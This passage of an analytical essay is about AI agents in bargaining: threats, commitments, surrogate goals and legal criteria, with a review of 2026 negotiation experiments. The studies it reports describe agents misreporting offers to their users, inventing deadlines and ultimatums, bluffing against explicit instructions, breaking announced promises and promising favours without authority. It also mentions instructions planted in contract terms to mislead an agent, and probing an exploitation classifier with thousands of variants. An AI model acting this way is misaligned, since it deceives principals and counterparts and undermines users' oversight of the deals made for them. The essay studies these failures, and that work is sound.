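An agent that has committed to demanding $6 and punishing any refusal cannot later join a lottery or accept the outcome of a simulated conflict, unless it left open what happens after a refusal. In a commitment race, an agent may still commit to punishing every refusal because that commitment is quicker to write.

Surrogate goals may be especially sensitive to timing. An agent that adopts one before deciding what to demand still has a reason to avoid provoking threats, because it cares about the surrogate target. If its principal sets the demands afterwards, knowing that threats will now be harmless, the principal has less reason for restraint. Counterparts that expect this may refuse to redirect their threats. DiGiovanni considers it arguable, but not settled, that surrogate goals work only if they come before other bargaining commitments.

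A sensible safety rule could also block surrogate goals by accident. Developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for surrogate goals when consulting a human is impossible. Developers would need to ensure that a system could not use this exception to justify other changes to its values.

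The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, and whether giving them information about safe Pareto improvements helps. It also wants to compile a checklist of decisions that could rule these improvements out, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option open when doing so takes little effort. DiGiovanni expects AI systems to use such improvements by default, but he doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. He reports that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given substantial background material.

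### What this offers a buyer facing a fixed price

Most take-it-or-leave-it offers involve no threat that a surrogate goal could redirect. If a shop won't sell a ream of paper for less than $8 and the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than $7, the shop keeps its paper and doesn't spend money to hurt the buyer.

The missed sale may still be wasteful. If the paper is worth $9 to the buyer and the shop would gain from any price above $6, they lose a $3 surplus. But choosing a price between $6 and $9 is the bargaining problem they started with. An efficient sale could leave either of them with no gain, so the theorem's minimum is zero, the same as they get without a deal. The same is true of the $10 discount. Two programs could list generous fallback splits, but the theorem gives them no reason to do so.

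An agent has more to gain from limiting the damage when a failed deal also causes other harm, such as a lawsuit, a halted production line or a long delay. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 that shrinks by 1% an hour. Each holds out for $6, or 60%, and one gives in after 50 hours. By then only about $6.05 is left, so the winner gets $3.63 and the loser $2.42. If a trusted server could simulate the standoff and apply the result immediately, they would get $6 and $4. Each agent would have to concede in the simulation when it would have conceded in reality, because an agent that ignored the simulated losses would never give in first.

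## How current AI agents handle firm offers, threats and promises

The agents in most bargaining experiments are language models given a written description of what their principal wants. They have no response policy unless someone writes one into their instructions, so researchers have to test when they concede and whether they stick to their own "final offers". Newer models have since replaced many of those tested below, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current agent would do. They still show how much results depend on the model and its instructions.

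### Holding out and giving way

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. Each side had a secret limit, and each negotiation lasted up to ten rounds. The two sides could write whatever they liked, but only an offer made through a separate command was binding.

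OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin each round. Under this pattern, a seller with a $100 minimum would ask for $304, then about $192, then about $141. Where a profitable deal existed, o3 closed 95.6% of its sales and took 77% of the gain. It succeeded by opening high and then lowering its price. A seller committed to $304 would have lost every buyer who valued the product at less.

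Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, giving up 67% of its remaining margin each round. It ended up with only 24.3% of the gain and still closed just 86.4% of its deals, the lowest rate among buyers.

For a third of the products, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so no price could benefit both. When o3 was the buyer, sellers agreed to a deal at a loss in 5% of these cases. GPT-4.1 agreed to one 11.5% of the time, although it could have walked away without losing anything. All five models were told to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, and leave if necessary, so the experiment partly measured how well each one followed this advice.

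Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to negotiate. After imitating transcripts from a stronger model, they roughly doubled their share of the gain but closed fewer deals. Further training, which rewarded them for their results against GPT-4.1, restored the number of deals but reduced their share again. The reward did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a deal at a loss. A developer who rewards an agent mainly for closing deals may therefore be teaching it to accept whatever a firm counterpart demands.

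Some models hold out or give way with little regard for their bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The house was worth $235,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. Each model played both sides 100 times. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain.

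The researchers then varied which side had a good alternative and plenty of time. When the prompt included details of the house, the typical price was $235,000 for GPT-4.1-nano and $225,000 for GPT-4o-mini, whether the seller or the buyer was in the stronger position. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but four small models from one company are weak evidence for that.

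Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between buyers and sellers in a supply chain, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the goods was. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the most capable models in none. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25.

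How the two sides divided the gain depended mostly on the discount factors written into the agents' prompts. A discount factor is the share of a deal's value that survives a round of delay, and both sides knew both figures. These figures accounted for 90% of the variation in the division that the design of the experiment could explain. But a company can write any figure into its agent's prompt, regardless of how much it would really lose by waiting. Stated patience can thus serve some of the same purpose as Schelling's delegate who has no authority to pay more. The experiment gave the counterpart the figure as a fact, but a counterpart elsewhere would have good reason to suspect that the company had made it up. Two companies that both chose very patient agents might also just take longer to agree.

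The split also varied by model. When the same model played both sides, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. More capable models did not reliably win a larger share against another company's model. For example, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gain as a seller in these matches.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then repeated the games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program. With three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% of the possible gain and people 59%. People proposed fairly even trades, which others often refused, while the language models proposed trades that were generous to the other side, which usually accepted. The statistical program demanded much more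 and was often refused, but it earned the most, between 74% and 80% of the possible gain. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the language models never had to answer the program's demands.

### One offer, or a counterpart that cannot move

The ultimatum game comes closer to B's problem. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which models, like people, turned down low offers unless instructed to maximise their payoff, though the results varied with the model and the wording. One sentence from a principal may therefore determine whether its agent accepts $1 out of $10. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models refused unfair offers more often after reading text designed to induce sadness or disgust, so a counterpart may also be able to influence the answer.

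*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that only one of twelve models, when acting as proposer, matched the average human offer of about 40%.

Some programmers already treat AI agents as easier to satisfy than people. The bargaining program in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) offers at least 37% of the money to a counterpart known to be human, 26% to one known to be an AI agent, and 32% if the counterpart's type is unknown. The minimum is higher for humans because people will give up money to reject a lopsided split. An AI agent that met this program would do better to hide that it was an AI.

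None of these offers came from a counterpart that had bound itself. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing binding commitments. It contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on simple games, including 379 based on Chicken. In one part of the study, six models read the scenarios with an added paragraph about a binding agreement. In Chicken, models that read that the other side would swerve often went straight. Because the same model played both sides, the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 38%. Non-binding messages raised it to 26%.

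Going straight is the best reply to a driver who is certain to swerve. A model that reasons this way might also swerve for a driver who is certain to go straight, which for B would mean taking the $4. But Cobben and colleagues tested commitments to give way, not commitments to a demand, and the models' only evidence of those commitments was a statement in the prompt.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, against scripted counterparts. In one of the six types of script, the counterpart plays hardball. The agent is not told which type it faces, so it cannot know whether holding out would move the counterpart. The surrogate-goal experiment did confront models with threats, but its prompts specified which kinds to give in to.

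Nobody appears to have tested how a language model responds when it can verify that its counterpart cannot change a demand, for instance by reading the counterpart's code or checking a deposit in escrow. There also seem to be no experiments on whether a language model can follow a policy of occasionally refusing, or whether counterparts would lower their demands if it did.

### Whether agents do what they announce

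If A writes that six is its final offer, B needs to know how well an AI agent's statements predict its actions. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games. Each model read that it had publicly announced an action, saw the other players' announcements, and then chose in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time, with rates ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen3 model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

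When the models could gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, they broke it 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense. In their written reasoning, they usually showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise. This is less surprising given that the researchers had chosen the announcements for them and the prompt told them to maximise their payout.

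In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game where five diners split a bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive dish, but only 15.3% in a game that pays everyone according to the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in the effort game but 61.9% in a game where somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost. In the games with the most broken announcements, the model's private plan had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time.

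Experience changed some of this behaviour. When all five diners were Claude agents, they broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and 12% to 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90% in all ten rounds.

Agents that broke an announcement were not always trying to cheat. Llama agents kept announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which gave them an average payoff of 2.99 each, against 2.00 for the GPT-5.2 agents. In a game with only two options, a counterpart could also predict an agent's choice very well from announcements that are false 98% of the time, but only if it knew the pattern, which changed from game to game.

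Mixing models caused a further problem because some treated other agents' announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. If A says "six is my limit" but A's model attaches no weight to such statements, B may take it literally and concede for no reason. Neither study measured bargaining demands directly, so neither shows how often an agent improves an offer after calling it final.

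Agents also promise things that are not theirs to give. In *Trilemma* (2026), 31 of 180 agents acting for employees offered another agent a favour, such as reviewing some work, without the agreement of the employee who would have to do it. Claude Opus 5 did so in 11 of 20 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. These offers hardly ever worked, as the other agent cited the favour as a reason for its decision only once. *Empty Commitments* (2026) defines a related failure, in which an agent promises something it has no way to bring about in time.

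One remedy is to use contracts instead of relying on the agent's word. Wyse and colleagues had agents negotiate contracts that a program enforced or another language model interpreted. Such contracts can make a promise between two agents reliable, but they don't help B determine whether A's unilateral demand is a bluff.

### When a user takes part

An agent may bargain differently when the person it represents is in the conversation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games, using eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In half the runs, the agent had only a written description of its user's preferences. In the other half, one side's agent could consult a user, played by another language model, who also had to approve the final deal.

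Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. They usually opened with larger demands, conceded in smaller steps and made about five offers instead of three. The gain was 25.9% in a game where two players split $100. Pan and colleagues call this game Ultimatum, but both sides could keep making proposals, so it did not test a single final offer.

The agents also bluffed more when they had a user, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs, compared with 2.9% without a user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Such bluffs were almost unrelated to how much the agent earned.

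These figures show that an agent may bluff even against its principal's instructions, so B could learn more by asking the principal whether it authorised a fixed limit than by asking the agent. B cannot work out from these figures alone how likely a particular "non-negotiable" is to be false, because that also depends on how often agents say it when it is true.

Pan and colleagues also looked for misconduct, such as misreporting offers or inventing deadlines, and tried versions in which the user took less part:

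| | No user | User only sends stock replies | User gives advice at the start | User takes part throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the agent's earnings | (baseline) | −0.3% | +7.0% | +13.7% |
| Runs with misconduct towards the other side | 2.6% | About 4% | About 4% | 5.5% |
| Runs with misconduct towards the user | Not possible | 8.6% | 8.8% | 14.3% |

A user who replied only with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" did not improve the agent's earnings, but misconduct still increased. Misconduct rates varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. In one run, an agent invented an ultimatum to push its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller would not go lower when the seller had never said so.

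The agents being compared differ in how they learn the preferences, as well as in whether somebody is watching. An agent without a user has them in its instructions, while an agent with a user has to ask for them. Some of the bluffing may come from agents misunderstanding the user's answers. Real users might also behave differently from simulated ones.

Models also behave differently depending on how the prompt describes the stakes. In GT-HarmBench's realistic versions of the prisoner's dilemma, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, models cooperated 47% of the time. When given only the payoffs, without the story, they chose the selfish option about 91% of the time. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories also made several models more selfish, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a few others hardly changed. A model given only a table of payoffs may therefore negotiate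 harder than the same model given a description of who would be hurt.

### Threats and escalation

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, studied how negotiations break down. Two agents, one representing self-driving cars and the other human drivers, bargained over road space. Both ran the small model Gemma3-12B. They had five rounds, and the value of a deal fell by 10% with each round. If they failed to agree, each group got road space in proportion to its traffic, with the value discounted as if the agents had settled in the last round. A breakdown therefore reduced the value by about a third compared with an immediate deal.

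The agents agreed in 750 of 1,080 trials (69.4%). Zhou and colleagues classified the tone of every message, with threats as a separate category from pushing and dismissing. They defined escalation as one agent pushing or dismissing and the other responding by raising its demand. Escalation occurred in every failed negotiation but in only 2.7% of successful ones.

The contrast is partly built into the definition, because two agents that raise their demands are moving away from a deal. It also doesn't describe a precommitted counterpart, which would keep its demand the same. The more useful finding is that harsh words alone did not prevent agreement. In successful negotiations, agents often lowered their demand in response to a push, even when their language stayed confrontational. The tone of an agent's messages also matched that of its private notes in only 44.5% of turns. B would do better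 to watch whether A changes its demand than how aggressively A writes.

### People on the other side, and real goods

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) had people in a laboratory divide 100 points with either another person or an agent based on GPT. The two sides took turns making up to three offers in total, and refusing the last one left both with nothing. People offered more to another person than to the AI agent. They were about equally willing to accept unfair offers from either when nobody received the AI agent's earnings. When those earnings might go to another participant, people accepted the agent's unfair offers significantly more often.

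A commercial agent nearly always bargains for somebody, so counterparts may be more likely to accept its hard offers if it makes clear who benefits. However, Fu and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment with repeated ultimatum games in which people rejected bad offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person.

Agents have also begun to negotiate real transactions. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers. They also describe Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents bought and sold employees' personal belongings without a person approving each step. More capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones, but this comparison did not test whether results differed when a counterpart could not change its price.

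## Which criteria an AI agent could apply

A court examines a deal after the parties have made it. It can demand documents, question witnesses and undo a contract years later, as the trial judge did for Times Travel before the higher courts disagreed. But B has to answer A before the discount expires, and may know nothing about A except the demand and whatever A chooses to disclose.

Unlike a judge, B can also ask for proof, make a counter-offer, accept under protest or pass the demand to its principal. If B accepts a deal that the other side obtained by duress, its principal may be able to cancel it later, but a fair offer that B turns down is usually gone. This difference is a reason to accept in doubtful cases, though a weaker one when the stakes are too small for anyone to sue, or when other counterparts will learn that B gives in.

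B could ask six questions about a demand, drawn from contract law and game theory. A counterpart can fake some of the answers much more easily than others.

### Whether the threatened act is wrongful

B first has to work out what the counterpart will do if B refuses, and whether that would break the law or a contract. This is often the easiest of the six questions, because B's principal has a copy of any contract.

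A counterpart can hide a wrongful threat behind neutral words. A supplier might report "capacity problems" that a priority fee would solve, and a criminal who has broken into a firm's website might offer to sell the firm a security review. A supplier can also invent a late payment that would entitle it to stop deliveries, but B can check that claim against its principal's records.

A false accusation can be expensive, because if B treats a lawful suspension as a breach and cancels the contract, a court may decide that B's principal broke it. When the threat is ambiguous, B does better to ask which contract term the supplier is relying on. When the threat is plainly criminal, giving in is the worse mistake, because it invites another demand and may itself be illegal, for instance if the criminal is under sanctions.

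### Whether it would happen anyway

Applying Elhauge's test for contrived threats requires working out what the counterpart would do if it could not make threats. B can't observe this directly, but it can look at what other customers pay, whether the counterpart has other buyers, and whether the counterpart's raw materials have risen in price. B can also ask a supplier to document its higher costs.

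Much of this evidence is easy to invent. In one negotiation that Pan and colleagues describe, an agent threatened to turn to other prospective buyers, although the game had none. Agents used this kind of unsupported pressure in fewer than 1% of runs, but a company could instruct its agent to make such claims, or run a second agent that poses as a rival bidder.

Suppose again that a buyer has a contract for a part at 100, values it at 200, and faces a demand for 140. If she pays, she gains 60. If she refuses, she gains 100 if the seller backs down and 30 if it breaks the contract. She should therefore refuse only if she thinks the seller is more than 43% likely to back down.

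The chance that a seller will back down is not the same as the chance that its threat is contrived, because a seller that has locked in a contrived demand won't back down. A buyer can use Elhauge's test to judge whether she has been treated badly enough to complain to a court, but the test is a poor guide to what will happen if she says no today.

### Whether the commitment targets this agent

A shop that set its price last year did not have B in mind. To find out whether a counterpart did, B can compare the demand with the terms other customers get, or request a quote without naming its principal. It can also ask whether the counterpart committed before or after learning whom it would face.

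A counterpart can prove that its rule predates the negotiation by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the rule, beforehand. But it could publish hashes of a hundred rules and later reveal whichever suits it best. To rule this out, B would need a public log of every rule the counterpart has registered, and some assurance that the counterpart isn't using other names. A rule can also look general but apply to only one firm, for example if it charges more to "customers in this district that have reordered the same part three times since March".

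A different response policy might have changed a targeted demand, but one refusal barely affects a fixed price. If B mistakes a fixed price for a targeted demand, it may turn down a good purchase without gaining anything.

But many targeted terms are harmless, such as a discount for a large order or a higher price for a customer in a remote place. B should be more suspicious if the price depends on how few alternatives its principal has than if it depends on the cost of serving the principal.

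### Whether the agent can verify the commitment

B can inspect code, check an attestation or look up a deposit in escrow, but a counterpart can show it a real constraint without mentioning that a manager can still close the deal by phone. If time remains, B can test the commitment by making a counter-offer. This usually carries little risk, unless the counterpart's software treats any reply other than "yes" as a refusal.

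B misses out on a better price if it believes a bluff, and loses the deal if it dismisses a real commitment. Losing the deal is usually worse when the offer leaves B's principal with most of the gain, and missing the better price is usually worse when the offer leaves the principal almost nothing.

An agent can't tell whether a demand is legitimate by verifying the commitment behind it. An extortionist can make a verifiable commitment, and an honest shop usually can't prove that it will never lower its price. If an agent announces that it yields only to verified commitments, its counterparts also learn exactly what kind of commitment to build.

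### What else the principal could do

B's principal knows better than anyone how much stock it has, when that stock will run out and which other suppliers it has used, so a counterpart can't easily fake this answer. But the counterpart can change the answer, for example by buying up the remaining stock, setting a deadline too short for a search, or continuing to promise delivery until the other suppliers have sold out.

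If B overestimates the alternatives, its principal may end up with nothing. If it underestimates them, its principal overpays, but that usually costs less when a factory is about to stop production. B should keep a log of the suppliers it contacts. Loral won its case against Austin partly because it had asked ten other manufacturers, and B's log could provide similar evidence. B has good reason to withhold the log from the counterpart during the negotiation, since it would reveal how badly its principal needs the deal.

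A lack of alternatives is thus a reason to accept now and also evidence for challenging the deal later.

### Whether the terms hide a surprise

An agent can read all the terms, compare them with those of similar contracts and estimate what each unusual clause might cost. A seller can make this harder by spreading the terms over several linked documents, or by reserving the right to change them after the sale. It can also plant instructions for the agent to report that the contract is standard.

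B should raise this alarm readily, because a false alarm takes little of the principal's time. Suppose the principal needs two minutes, worth $1, to look at a clause, and a harmful clause would cost $200. The alarm is worth raising if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the clause is harmful and that the principal would reject it. B should still limit the number of warnings, because someone who gets thirty about one purchase will probably stop reading them.

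### Five demands

The six questions give different answers when B applies them to these demands:

- A shop charges every customer $8 for a ream of paper.
- The only supplier of a part offers a new contract, provided that the buyer gives up a claim for past overcharging.
- A supplier that has promised parts at $100 threatens to stop delivering unless the price rises to $140.
- A counterpart finds out that it is dealing with B, which is known to accept any positive amount, and then locks in a demand for $9 of the $10 discount.
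- Criminals threaten to publish a firm's customer records unless it pays them $5,000.

| | Fixed price | Contract with waiver | Threat to stop delivering | Locked-in $9 | Extortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the act wrongful? | No | Usually not | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would it happen anyway? | Yes | Unclear | Only if costs have really risen | No outside price to compare | Probably not |
| Does it target this party? | No | Not if all buyers get the same terms | Usually | Yes | Often not |
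| Can the agent verify it? | Seldom | Partly | Seldom | Yes | Seldom |
| Are there alternatives? | Many | None | Few at short notice | Only ordering alone | Police, lawyers, security experts |
| Is there a hidden surprise? | Unlikely | Yes, if the waiver is buried | No | No | The criminals may keep a copy |

The shop is the easy case, and it shows why an agent should not occasionally refuse offers in every setting. Suppose the paper costs the shop $6 and is worth $9 to the buyer. Splitting the $3 surplus equally would give a price of $7.50, so an agent that follows Yudkowsky's formula would accept $8 just under three times in four. It would lose an average of about 25 cents per shopping trip without changing the shop's price.

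When the supplier threatens to stop delivering parts, whether the act is wrongful and whether the supplier would do it anyway can point to different responses. If its costs have risen far enough, the threatened breach is wrongful, but the supplier would commit it even if it could not bargain. An agent that resists every wrongful threat would lose the parts, while one that asks to see the accounts might save the deal. If the accounts don't support the demand and the parts are urgent, the agent can accept under protest and leave its principal to sue. It should not assure the supplier that the new price is final if its principal plans to challenge it.

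The waiver looks acceptable if B only compares signing with losing the contract. If the new contract would earn $100,000 and the old claim has a 60% chance of recovering $20,000, the buyer gives up $12,000 on average to keep $100,000. But an English court would probably enforce the waiver, so B can't assume its principal can reverse the decision later. B can at least ask the supplier to put the waiver in a separate document and find out whether the contract is available without it.

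The criteria conflict most over the locked-in demand for $9. The act is lawful, the commitment is real, nothing is hidden and B can't get the discount elsewhere. All of this favours taking the $1, and only the targeting counts against it. Suppose another counterpart will soon demand $9 too, but will ask for only $5 if it hears that B refuses such offers. Refusing costs B $1 now and would gain it $4 later, so refusing is worthwhile if the chance of changing the later demand is above one in four. If no one will hear of the refusal, B should take the $1 and change its policy before the next negotiation.

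The extortionists' demand passes the generality test that the $9 demand fails, because criminals often send the same message to thousands of firms. A general demand can therefore still be plainly illegitimate. B should not pay the extortionists on its own initiative. It should also not send a defiant refusal, because its principal may need time to call the police and protect its customers.

### Kokotajlo's test for being exploited

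An agent might have one built-in sense of when someone is exploiting it, instead of asking six questions. Kokotajlo proposed this in a discussion of commitment races. He suspects that no simple decision theory handles such races well, and that many ordinary people may do better than the best simple algorithm. He therefore suggests starting with an expected-value maximiser and adding a near-absolute rule against being exploited.

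In Kokotajlo's first version, the agent has a classifier, a component that estimates whether an imagined situation would be exploitation. The agent runs it constantly while deciding what to do, and avoids any action that triggers it strongly. In his second version, the agent treats being exploited as an enormous loss. He suspects the two may be equivalent but isn't sure.

Counting exploitation as a loss and using a classifier to screen for it would probably lead to different decisions when the agent is uncertain. Suppose the agent counts exploitation as a loss of $1 million and sees a 1% chance that a contract is exploitative. It would turn down the contract unless it was worth more than $10,000. If it instead used a classifier that rejects contracts only when exploitation is very likely, it could sign even if the contract was worth less.

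Kokotajlo himself worries that a counterpart might find an exploitative demand that doesn't trigger the classifier, and that the classifier might be so clumsy that the agent loses good deals. The first worry is serious for commercial agents, because a counterpart may be able to rent the same model and practise on it. If the classifier misses one exploitative demand in 1,000 and the misses are independent, a counterpart that tries 5,000 versions has a 99% chance of finding one that gets through.

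He answers that an agent facing someone who can simulate it in detail is in trouble whatever it does. The agent could also treat any deal as exploitation if the other side found it by searching a simulation of the agent. It would then be vulnerable only when it didn't know about the simulation. He also imagines a classifier that the agent can revise through moral reasoning, much as courts reinterpret a constitution. The agent would also apply the current classifier to that reasoning, so that nobody could use the revision to introduce a weakness.

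The worry about clumsiness is harder to answer for an agent that mostly makes purchases. Suppose 1% of the firm offers it receives are exploitative, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 offers, it would flag 95 exploitative ones and 495 ordinary ones. If the agent refused every flagged offer, about five in six of its refusals would be mistakes, so it would do better to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely.

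A critic in the same discussion objected that the rule deters only counterparts that respond to it. Kokotajlo replied that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit, so nobody can exploit a rock. An agent that never gives in can't be exploited by threats either, though he accepted that it may still get hurt. The rule's value therefore depends on how many counterparts will carry out their threats for no gain.

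### DiGiovanni's objection

DiGiovanni thinks that people who study AI bargaining rely too much on notions like exploitation. Saying that Bob refuses a demand because he "doesn't want to be exploited" doesn't explain why refusing would be good for him. DiGiovanni would instead list Bob's options, ask how Bob expects the other side's program to respond to each, and see which one Bob expects to turn out best.

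He made up an example to show how the shorthand can mislead. Suppose A has offered to take part in a safe Pareto improvement if B's program meets certain conditions, and B has so far avoided learning about A's decisions. B may have no reason to expect that learning about this particular offer would hurt it. But someone who thinks of B as wanting to "move first" might conclude that B should ignore the offer, since responding would mean moving second. Talk of "bargaining power" can cause the same confusion by suggesting that any way of reducing conflict must weaken somebody's position.

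DiGiovanni accepts that rules of thumb may capture something the current models leave out, but he wants a reason to believe that they do. He also accepts that future agents may use a rule of thumb if people and current AI systems find it intuitive.

He objects to how researchers predict and explain bargaining, but the objection applies equally to an agent that relies on a classifier. A classifier trained on examples of pressure might flag an offer to settle a dispute by lottery, even though the lottery would help both sides. The right answer to the $9 demand depends on whether anyone would hear of the refusal, but the classifier would treat the demand the same way in both cases.

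An agent with seconds to answer can't work through every consequence, however, and its beliefs about a stranger's program may be little better than guesses. Its developers can do much of that work in advance and give it a simple rule, along with the conditions under which the rule makes sense. This also avoids the weakness Kokotajlo saw in agents that look only at consequences, because DiGiovanni's method can compare whole policies before a threat arrives.

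### The agent's mandate

B may not have the authority to adopt even a well-chosen policy, because its principal bears the loss from every refusal. A developer that gives the same policy to 1,000 customers' agents might make those customers better off on average, but the loss from each refusal falls on one customer. That customer should know about the policy and be able to switch it off.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, deals with similar conflicts. Under the American Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its authority, follow lawful instructions, take reasonable care, and pass on information it has reason to know the principal would want. The Restatement's comments treat computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so B does not owe these duties itself. They may still bind a company that has agreed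 to act for B's principal, and they are a sensible standard for designing B.

A mandate to buy paper does not obviously include authority to give up legal claims, admit fault or pay criminals. B should refer such demands to its principal, along with any demand outside its price range. It should also tell the counterpart about the limit on its authority, because an unauthorised deal can still bind the principal if the principal's own conduct led the counterpart to reasonably believe that B could make it. Disclosing the limit also helps B hold out, as the absent board helped Schelling's buyer.

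Referral works only if the principal gets an accurate account. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents misreported the negotiation to their users, or left out an important alternative, in about 13% of runs. One told its user the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. A third said it would make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, then blamed "the system". A principal should therefore see the counterpart's original message and deadline as well as the agent's summary.

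If the offer will expire before the principal can answer, B needs instructions in advance. The principal might allow B to accept a price up to 10% above the usual one without asking, but tell B to let the offer lapse if it requires a waiver.

### What developers tell their models

The companies that build the models also set limits on how they treat the other side. The January 2026 text of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, discusses a Claude agent that negotiates for one person against another person's AI agent. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing its interests. It should be courteous to other agents that are courteous, but may treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial. It should treat instructions in their messages as information, not commands, so it can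 learn something about the counterpart from "you must accept within one minute" but doesn't have to hurry.

The honesty standard is stricter than that of much human haggling. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, though it can keep its opinions to itself. A Claude agent could therefore decline to reveal its principal's highest price, but it should not call a flexible target "non-negotiable". Actual models fall short of the constitution's standards. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 misinformed or improperly pressed the other side in 12.9% of its runs with a user present, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 8.1%. Both rates were above the average for all eight models. Most of these cases were inaccurate statements about the negotiation, which may have been errors rather than lies.

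Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, but Askell and Carlsmith think firm rules make sense where their absence "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". That reasoning supports a fixed policy for responding to threats, but not one for every firm price, since most shops are not trying to manipulate anyone. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to ask when an instruction is truly ambiguous, but not to check in more than a simple task requires.

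OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version groups its guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent, honesty and care. Care extends to people the model does not serve. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this as considering the circumstances of everyone affected and following the relevant social and professional norms. In business, those norms allow an agent to hold firm on a price but not to invent a rival bidder.

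Under OpenAI's Model Spec, users and developers direct the model within limits that OpenAI sets. A counterpart is neither a user nor a developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this chain of command essentially unchanged in the new version. The update lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk and adds a note that models should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. For example, if B's principal has forbidden B to issue ultimatums, B should not start a subagent that can say only "six or nothing".

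According to Mowshowitz, the Spec tells models to check with the user when they expect the user might not endorse a request on reflection. But models should not treat their prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If B's principal has told it to take whatever discount it can get, B can explain that accepting $4 may encourage harder demands later. If the principal still wants the $4, B should accept it.
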